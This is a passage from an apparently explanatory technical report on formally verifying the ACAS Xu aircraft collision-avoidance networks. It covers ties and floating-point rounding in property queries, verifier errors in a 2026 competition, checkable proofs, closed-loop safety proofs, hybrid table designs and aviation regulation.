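Checking beforehand that the allowed sets are compatible, as suggested earlier, avoids this, but comparing them two at a time isn't enough. Suppose three overlapping boxes allow {weak left, weak right}, {weak right, strong left} and {strong left, weak left}. Any two of these sets share an advisory, but no advisory is in all three. If every two boxes in a group overlap, then all the boxes in the group have a point in common, so it is enough to find such groups and check whether their allowed sets share an advisory.

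### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| property loss | nothing without a separate proof | violations that the attack missed |
| ART | the property holds if the loss reaches zero | the loss may stay above zero |
| SpecRepair | the property holds if the verifier confirms it | the repair may fail, or break other properties |
| correcting layer | the property holds at every input unless requirements conflict | the replacement advisory may be wrong |
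| safety net | the table's advisory inside the stored boxes | errors outside those boxes |

The correcting layer has the strongest guarantee for the requirements as written, but it does nothing outside their boxes. If the region where the network wrongly issues clear of conflict extends past the edge of a box, the layer corrects only the part inside, and the network still issues the wrong advisory for an intruder slightly farther away. Retraining can move the whole boundary of that region, but it may also move other boundaries that were right.

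An engineer can also repair the network first and then add the layer. The layer would then have to correct the output only on the violating share of the box, which for property 2 on the five networks measured above is very probably at most about 5%.

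## Ties, rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A verifier can report UNSAT for "never clear of conflict" even though the onboard program issues that advisory somewhere in the box. The scores may tie, the program may round them differently from the verifier's calculation, or the verifier may be wrong.

### Ties

The program around the network issues the advisory with the lowest score. When two advisories tie for the lowest, the program decides which to issue, often by taking the first in its list. Suppose clear of conflict and weak left both score 12, and the other turns score more. A program that takes the first will issue clear of conflict if it comes before weak left in the list, and weak left otherwise.

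This is why a never-property requires some other advisory to score strictly better than the forbidden one, and why its query uses ≤. Since 12 ≤ 12, the tied input meets all four conditions for a counterexample and the verifier reports SAT. If the query used < instead, the tied input wouldn't count as a counterexample, and the verifier could report UNSAT for a network whose program issues clear of conflict there. An always-query needs ≤ for the same reason.

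An engineer who knows the tie-breaking rule could write an exact query. If the first advisory in the list wins ties, advisory c needs a strictly lower score than every advisory before it and a score no higher than that of any advisory after it. But the proof would depend on the tie-breaking code, which someone may later change, so using ≤ throughout is safer.

Published definitions differ on whether a tie is a violation. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, search for an input where the expected label's margin over some other label is zero or less, so a tie is a violation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the expected label's score equal the maximum, so a tie is allowed. Under their definition, a network could satisfy "always strong right" even if another advisory ties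 with strong right at some inputs.

### When rounding changes the winner

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't represent 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 and rounds it to 2<sup>24</sup>. Szász and colleagues point out that 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> therefore comes to 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision.

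That is enough to change an advisory. Suppose a network computes the score for clear of conflict as this sum, weak left scores 0.5, and the other turns score more:

| Calculation | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Advisory issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 1 | 0.5 | weak left |
| single precision, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> | 0 | 0.5 | clear of conflict |
| single precision, 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | weak left |

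The property "never clear of conflict" holds for the exact network but not for the program in the second row. If weak left scored 0 instead, the same rounding would produce a tie.

The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues exploited this by giving a digit-reading network extra units that compute similar sums. The result determined whether the network behaved normally or gave wrong answers. One version, run with the PyTorch library on a GPU, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time.

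They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. All ten missed both the version triggered by a change of precision and the hardest version triggered by the order of additions. The second failure matters less in practice, because none of the eight environments they tried activated that version. Even a verifier that calculated exactly would have missed both, since the fault appears only when the network runs with rounding.

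These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones, using a robustness checker that calculates exactly and whose code has been formally proved correct. Murray found false guarantees on three normally trained image classifiers only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. A search starting from real test images found no false guarantees at the usual sizes of change.

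Murray then added a million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker still guaranteed that no permitted change would alter the label of 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found such a change for 24 of them. The large numbers had caused rounding errors, as 2<sup>24</sup> does in the example above.

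### Requiring a minimum margin

The defence is to prove more than a positive margin. Let E be a limit on how far rounding can move the margin between any two scores anywhere in the region. The counterexample queries become:

- for never c: m<sub>c,j</sub>(x) ≥ −E for every rival j
- for always c: m<sub>j,c</sub>(x) ≥ −E for some rival j

If the first query is UNSAT, then at every point some rival beats c by more than E. Rounding can reduce that lead by at most E, so the rival stays strictly ahead. In the example, rounding moves the margin by 1, so E must be at least 1. Weak left leads by only 0.5, so the stricter query correctly returns SAT.

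To use an existing specification file, an engineer can shift c's score by E in the copy of the network given to the verifier. If the lowest score wins, the engineer lowers c's score for a never-property and raises it for an always-property.

Murray calculates such a limit layer by layer:

1. Start with an error of zero, because the program receives the input exactly.
2. At each layer, multiply the error so far by the most that the layer can stretch it.
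3. Add the layer's own rounding error. For a sum of n products in single precision, this is at most about n × 2<sup>−24</sup> times the total size of the products, in whatever order the program adds them.
4. At the last layer, do the same for the difference between two scores.

For a sum over 50 units, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the factor in step 3 is about 3 in a million. The calculation must also confirm that no number becomes too large for the format.

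As a result, some true properties no longer pass. On five of six test networks, the share of inputs that Murray's method could guarantee fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, an image classifier, it fell from 46% to 19%. Comparing each single-precision run with a double-precision one gave tighter limits and raised the share to 33%. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method could not guarantee any inputs.

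### Rounding inside the verifier

Rounding can also lead a verifier to a wrong conclusion about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. This may have happened when Reluplex reported a counterexample to property 2 on N<sub>4,2</sub>. ReluVal's developers attributed that counterexample to rounding.

The standard precaution is directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Tsao and Talbot note that PyRAT does this on an ordinary processor but not on a GPU, where PyTorch has no setting for the rounding direction. They ran several verifiers on nine queries with known answers, after switching off the attacks that normally search for counterexamples first. On a GPU, PyRAT reported UNSAT for two queries that have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes on an ordinary processor and one of them on a GPU.

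α,β-CROWN had answered all such queries correctly in the 2025 competition with its attacks switched on. An attack can hide a fault in the proving code by finding the counterexample first. If the counterexample is hard to find, the attack may miss it, and the faulty code may then report a false proof.

Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, uses directed rounding on a GPU and made no mistakes. But it settled only two of the nine queries, both SAT, so the test provides little evidence about whether JET's UNSAT answers are reliable. PyRAT with directed rounding settled only one query within the five-minute limit.

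### How the competition checks counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input that met only the loosened conditions, and both answers could count as correct.

In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ignored any scores the tool reported and ran the network themselves, using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. They then sorted the results:

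- If the scores met the output conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had answered UNSAT received a penalty.
- If the scores missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample couldn't be used against other tools.
- Otherwise the answer was incorrect.

For example, in a counterexample to "never clear of conflict", clear of conflict might score 12.00005 and weak left 12. This counterexample falls in the middle category because clear of conflict narrowly fails to tie. Keeping the software unchanged makes such decisions repeatable, but a different computer could still classify a borderline input differently.

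### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result in the regular track:

| Tool | ACAS Xu | All regular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 46 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 14 |
| ACT | 3 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |

The counts include SAT answers without a valid counterexample, so not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. That probably explains Agate's 46 errors on ACAS Xu, where 47 queries have counterexamples and it received credit for none. Agate also couldn't handle strict inequalities, so it may have misread some specifications.

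ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47 false ACAS Xu properties, so at least two of its three errors were false alarms on true properties. nnenum proved all 139 true properties, so its one error was on a false property, which it either wrongly reported as proved or tried to refute with an invalid counterexample.

Both of SobolBox's errors were on the image-generating networks, and they probably come from its reliance on estimated output ranges. On the same benchmark it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. The organisers marked an UNSAT answer wrong only if some tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refuted would have earned full points.

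### Benchmarks with known answers

Queries whose answers are known in advance can expose such errors. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution, and whether a formula has one determines the correct answer to its query. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so a claimed proof for one of these networks is known to be false even if every tool misses the counterexample.

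The 2026 rules didn't use this knowledge for scoring, but Ladner and colleagues list it as something to explore for future competitions. Such a benchmark can expose a faulty verifier, but it can't confirm a verifier's answer to a new query about an aircraft.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead output a proof of its UNSAT answer for a simpler program to check. In the L, R, C example, adding the query's two inequalities gives −0.4 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The proof only has to record a multiplier of 1 for each inequality. The checker then repeats the arithmetic without searching.

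For a larger network, the proof is a tree. Each branching point is a case split by the verifier, and each final branch has its own list of multipliers that leads to a contradiction (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). The tree may also include steps that justify tighter limits on the ReLU units. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

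*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou and tested them on ACAS Xu. Recording the proofs lengthened verification by only 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than verification. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the proof checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is vulnerable to some of the same errors as the verifier.

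Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, extended Marabou to write proofs in a standard format, which a separate program called Carcara checks without rounding. They compared it with NeuralSAT, whose own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, on 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| | PICID | PICID on 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT answers | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Average time to verify (seconds) | 631 | 618 | 76 |
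| Average time to check (seconds) | 503 | 1,014 | 2,816 |
| Proof passed every check | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Proof had a gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checker ran out of time or memory | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| No proof produced | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The 180 queries are probably properties 1 to 4 on each of the 45 networks, with the property holding in 135 cases. If so, Carcara confirmed 98 of those 135, or 73%. The queries for the other six properties contain an "or", which PICID doesn't yet support directly, so an always-property would need a separate proof for each rival advisory.

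The checks also caught mistakes. On a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs. In another case, PICID wrongly reported UNSAT, and the gaps in its proof showed which parts of the search could contain the error.

Ladner and colleagues name compulsory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. This would be hard for the fastest tools, which rely on many bounding methods that PICID avoids because they are difficult to justify step by step. PICID's proofs still require some trust, because they don't cover how PICID simplifies a query before the search starts, and nobody has formally verified Carcara.

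Carcara's checks also treat the network as an exact function, so they can't detect when rounding changes an advisory as the network runs. For a checked proof to cover the running program too, the query must include the minimum margin E.

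## From correct single advisories to avoided collisions

A network can meet every always-property and never-property that engineers write for it and still fail to prevent a collision. This is because each property concerns one advisory at one moment, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories, how both aircraft move in between, and how the system switches from one network to another.

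Suppose two aircraft are 20,000 feet apart at the same altitude, flying straight at each other at 500 feet per second each, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The network satisfies a requirement like property 3 by never issuing clear of conflict, but it alternates between strong left and strong right every second. The ownship's heading swings between 0 and 3 degrees to the left, which moves it only about 260 feet sideways by the time the aircraft meet. Twenty seconds of strong right would have moved it more than 4,700 feet to the right.

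These systems exist to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An always-property would rule out the alternation only inside its box, and some boxes cover only aircraft that are already that close. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right advisory when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, class every such situation as a near mid-air collision, so the network could satisfy property 5 and still issue the advisory too late to prevent one.

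### What the properties are good for

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the ACAS Xu properties as sanity checks that ought to hold but don't guarantee safety over time. The checks are still useful and quick to run. A specialist who knows nothing about neural networks can read "turn hard right when an intruder is close on the left" and object to it, and can also judge a counterexample, which consists of one situation and five scores.

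Checking the properties also reveals mistakes that counting simulated collisions would miss. For example, random search did not find the violation of property 7, and even a simulation that included it would probably have ended without a collision, because 100 seconds were left to recover.

A proof about one advisory needs no assumptions about how aircraft move, so it stays valid if the pilot reacts late or the intruder turns. Closed-loop proofs, which cover whole encounters, depend heavily on such assumptions.

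### Building the larger proof from never-properties

Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop method uses never-properties as its building blocks:

1. Divide the space of possible encounters into small boxes, or cells.
2. For each cell, network and advisory, ask a verifier whether the network never issues that advisory in the cell. This gives a list of the advisories that can win there.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin, such as those with the intruder at the edge of the sensors' range.
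4. For each marked cell and each advisory that can win in it, compute where the aircraft could be one second later. Every cell that this region touches is marked for the next second, along with any cell where a new intruder could appear.
5. Repeat step 4 until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision, or until the marked cells stop changing.

If the marked cells stop changing and none contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe however long the encounter lasts.

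For one cell and one network, step 2 might give these answers:

| Requirement | Verifier's answer | Can the advisory win? |
|---|---|---|
| never clear of conflict | UNSAT | no |
| never weak left | UNSAT | no |
| never weak right | SAT | yes |
| never strong left | UNSAT | no |
| never strong right | timeout | assume yes |

Step 4 then has to follow two futures from this cell, one with weak right and one with strong right. Treating a timeout as "yes" keeps the proof sound, but it may mean following a future that cannot happen. If the last query had also returned UNSAT, the five answers together would have proved "always weak right", and Step 4 would have had only one future to follow.

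Step 4 also needs limits on the aircraft's motion. Suppose an intruder in level flight is 200 to 220 feet above an ownship that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The only possible advisory is to descend, and the pilot responds by accelerating downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is between 204.1 and 226.1 feet above the ownship. If each cell is 20 feet high, this range overlaps two cells, so the method treats everything from 200 to 240 feet as reachable. This widens the range from 22 feet to 40, and such errors can build up from one second to the next.

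Therefore, if the method finds no near mid-air collision, the real system can't have one either, as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits. If it does find one, the danger may be real, or it may appear only because the cells are too coarse.

### Two systems proved safe

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS tells the aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. Both systems use smaller networks than ACAS Xu, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. They issue the advisory with the highest score.

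| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 9 | 5 |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Verifier's computing time (CPU-hours) | 5.54 | 227 |

The verifier was ReluVal, and it needed less than half a millisecond per query on average.

For VerticalCAS, they assumed that the intruder flies level and tested how far the ownship's acceleration could depart from its expected value:

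| Permitted departure (feet per second squared) | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft meet horizontally (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

A departure of 5 gives a pilot who follows an advisory plenty of leeway. After an order to climb, it allows any acceleration from 7.2 to 17.2, a wider range than the 8.33 to 16.2 the designers assumed when they computed the system's table. For clear of conflict, the proof allows accelerations of up to 8 in either direction, less than the 10.7 the designers allowed.

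The HorizontalCAS proof is more fragile. It fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and it assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate while the intruder flies straight. Under these conditions the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily, and proved them safe with turn rates that vary by up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft had the same speed.

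The method also shows how late the system can start to act. The proof succeeds for intruders that start anywhere outside a circle extending 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it, but fails if the circle extends only 10,000 feet ahead. At these speeds, a wrong advisory about an intruder outside the larger circle is a nuisance but needn't cause a collision.

Two further experiments produced the kind of alternation described at the start of this section. In the first, the pilot of a VerticalCAS aircraft could be up to three seconds late in following advisories. The network might advise a descent, then reverse its advice because the aircraft had climbed past the intruder while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. Near mid-air collisions became reachable, but a rule against reversing more than once removed them.

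The second experiment allowed errors of up to 5% in the intruder's measured position for HorizontalCAS. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because in many cells the network could issue either strong left or strong right, whatever the previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in the design or forbidding repeated reversals in flight.

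### Star sets on the ACAS Xu networks

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues studied the original ACAS Xu networks in ten scenarios where both aircraft fly at the same altitude. These scenarios involve only five of the 45 networks. In most of them, the aircraft will collide unless the ownship turns. The speeds and headings are fixed in each scenario, but the ownship can start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet. The intruder flies straight, and the system issues an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

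The calculation uses star sets in place of fixed cells. When the network could issue more than one advisory for a set of positions, the calculation splits and follows each advisory separately. It must record which positions led to which advisory. With two possible advisories at every step, this gives 512 sets at the tenth step, whereas a calculation that combined positions and advisories without that record would have 781,250.

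Both tools, NNV and nnenum, proved the ownship safe in all ten scenarios. In seven of the ten, the intruder approaches from the side, and an earlier study that used ReluVal's interval method had verified only 75% of the area in those scenarios. One likely reason for the difference is that the positions and headings an aircraft can reach in a turn form a slanted shape. A box around that shape also contains states that the aircraft can't reach, while a star can follow the slant.

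On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per scenario and NNV took about 39 hours. Part of the difference comes from how they model the aircraft's motion. NNV computes guaranteed bounds on the curved paths, while nnenum approximates the paths with linear equations fitted to simulations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't bound the error of that approximation, so NNV's proofs are stronger evidence.

Small differences in the model can change the advisory and the aircraft's path. In two scenarios, the tools' simulations led to different advisories at one step. In one of these, the aircraft's positions then differed by up to 1,100 feet, although both paths were safe.

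### Working backwards from a collision

Ten scenarios leave most encounters unexamined. Bak and Tran set out to cover the full range of speeds, angles and altitude changes for the same networks, and found that the system isn't safe.

Their method starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small parts, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were converging in altitude.
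2. For each part, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
3. Round the earlier situations to points on a grid and run the networks at those points. Keep only the points where a network issues the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Go back another second and repeat. If no points are left, the part is safe. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a collision.

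The rounding in step 3 makes a neural network verifier unnecessary, because every situation that rounds to the same point gets the same advisory. But a safety proof then covers only a system that rounds its inputs in the same way during flight. Collisions are easier to confirm, because Bak and Tran could replay each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

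Several assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. The first search divided the collisions into 1,267,200 parts. Finding a collision that also occurred with the original networks usually took less than a minute.

In one case the network issues a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the ownship is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. Certification studies often compare the number of collisions with and without the system, and a system can do well on that measure even if it causes some collisions.

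A third collision comes at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle input jumps from −π to π, although the aircraft have hardly moved. A property over a box of inputs on one side of the jump would not compare the advisories on the two sides.

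Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each type of encounter, under the same favourable assumptions:

| | Same altitude throughout | Altitude difference shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards (feet per second) | 882 | 964 |

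An average of 0.07 collisions per batch means seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A test campaign the size of one batch would very likely have missed the problem.

These collisions don't contradict the ten star-set proofs. In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the intruder flew at 998 feet per second on average and the ownship at 133. Of the ten scenarios, the one where the intruder is fastest relative to the ownship has the intruder at 600 feet per second and the ownship at 205.

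Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases on a machine with 128 virtual processors, but it checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks. The HorizontalCAS proof doesn't have this weakness, because its aircraft approach each other by at most 385 feet per second and are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check.

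To compare with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds. Even if all 128 processors were busy throughout, that is about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for the cell method. However, the cell method's result covers the networks without rounding and can allow for variation in how the aircraft move.

### Using the table where the network differs

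A different approach is to prove that the network does what the original table would do. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid that uses the network where it matches the table and the table everywhere else. This hybrid is an earlier form of the safety net that Christensen and colleagues describe.

The table's grid divides the input space into boxes. For each box, the designers take the advisories that the table gives at the corners as the allowed set, then check that the network can issue no others inside the box. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the requirement is an always-property. If the network can issue any advisory outside the allowed set, the box fails the check and the system stores the table's entries for that box.

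The designers checked 304,000 boxes for aircraft at the same altitude, with the speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. A fast, incomplete verifier went through them in about 15 minutes. Exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it couldn't settle, mostly those where the system advises a turn.

For networks of the original ACAS Xu design, the list of failed boxes was 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. For two sets of networks that the designers trained themselves, the list was about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. According to Pagetti's (2023) slides on the hybrid design, replacing the tables with networks reduces the size from 4 GB to 3 MB.

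The fixed speeds are the main gap. The designers argue that these speeds usually represent the worst case, but that doesn't rule out exceptions. Letting the speeds vary would give about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many. At the same rate, the exact checks alone would take more than 600 years on the same equipment, although newer verifiers are much faster and many computers could share the work.

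The hybrid is also only as safe as the table. Its designers accept this because the authorities have already recognised the standard that contains the table. The hybrid may still send the aircraft along a different path than the table would in some encounters. If a box has strong left at one corner and strong right at another, the network may issue either advisory anywhere inside the box. The designers therefore also compare the two systems in simulated encounters.

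They present all this as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Theirs has about 120 elements. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops reusable patterns for such arguments, based on a draft industry standard, and applies them to ACAS Xu.

### What regulators ask for

That standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unfinished. The European body EUROCAE is writing it jointly with the American organisation SAE, and invited comments on the draft in 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In August 2025, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

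Regulators are also still writing the rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

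A draft of EASA's technical guidance followed in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends earlier versions to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. That could matter for an unmanned aircraft that follows its advisories automatically.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says it expects an applicant to show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and the applicant should explain how the evidence connects to the aircraft's safety assessment. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

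A proof of "never clear of conflict" over a box can supply part of that evidence, because it covers every edge case inside the box. But the applicant still has to show that the boxes cover the operational domain and that correct advisories prevent collisions. A closed-loop proof addresses collision prevention directly, while the hybrid design relies on the accepted table for it.

EASA's 2024 guidance has a section on surrogate models, which approximate a slower or more complex reference model. A network that replaces a table of computed scores seems to fit that description. EASA asks applicants to record the reference model's accuracy and to identify, document and mitigate the uncertainty added by approximating it. The hybrid design does much of this by finding the boxes where the network fails to match the table and using the table there. EASA also warns that sharp jumps in the reference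 model can cause difficulties, and the ACAS Xu tables have such jumps at short range.

EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods can meet them, according to Werner (2026) in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Still, EASA has shown interest in formal proofs. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined their use in assuring machine-learning systems. A later EASA research project chose ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. Its interim findings, which EASA published, describe formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives.

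Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on assuring machine-learning systems, using an automated runway-alignment system as the example. The report is research and sets no requirements.

According to EASA's 2026 paper, a tool needs formal approval, known as qualification, if people rely on its output for safety without independently checking all of it. With such a check, the tool may not need qualification. EASA applies this rule to AI-based tools, but the same reasoning suits a neural network verifier. An applicant could have the verifier qualified, or have it produce proofs that a separate, simpler program checks.
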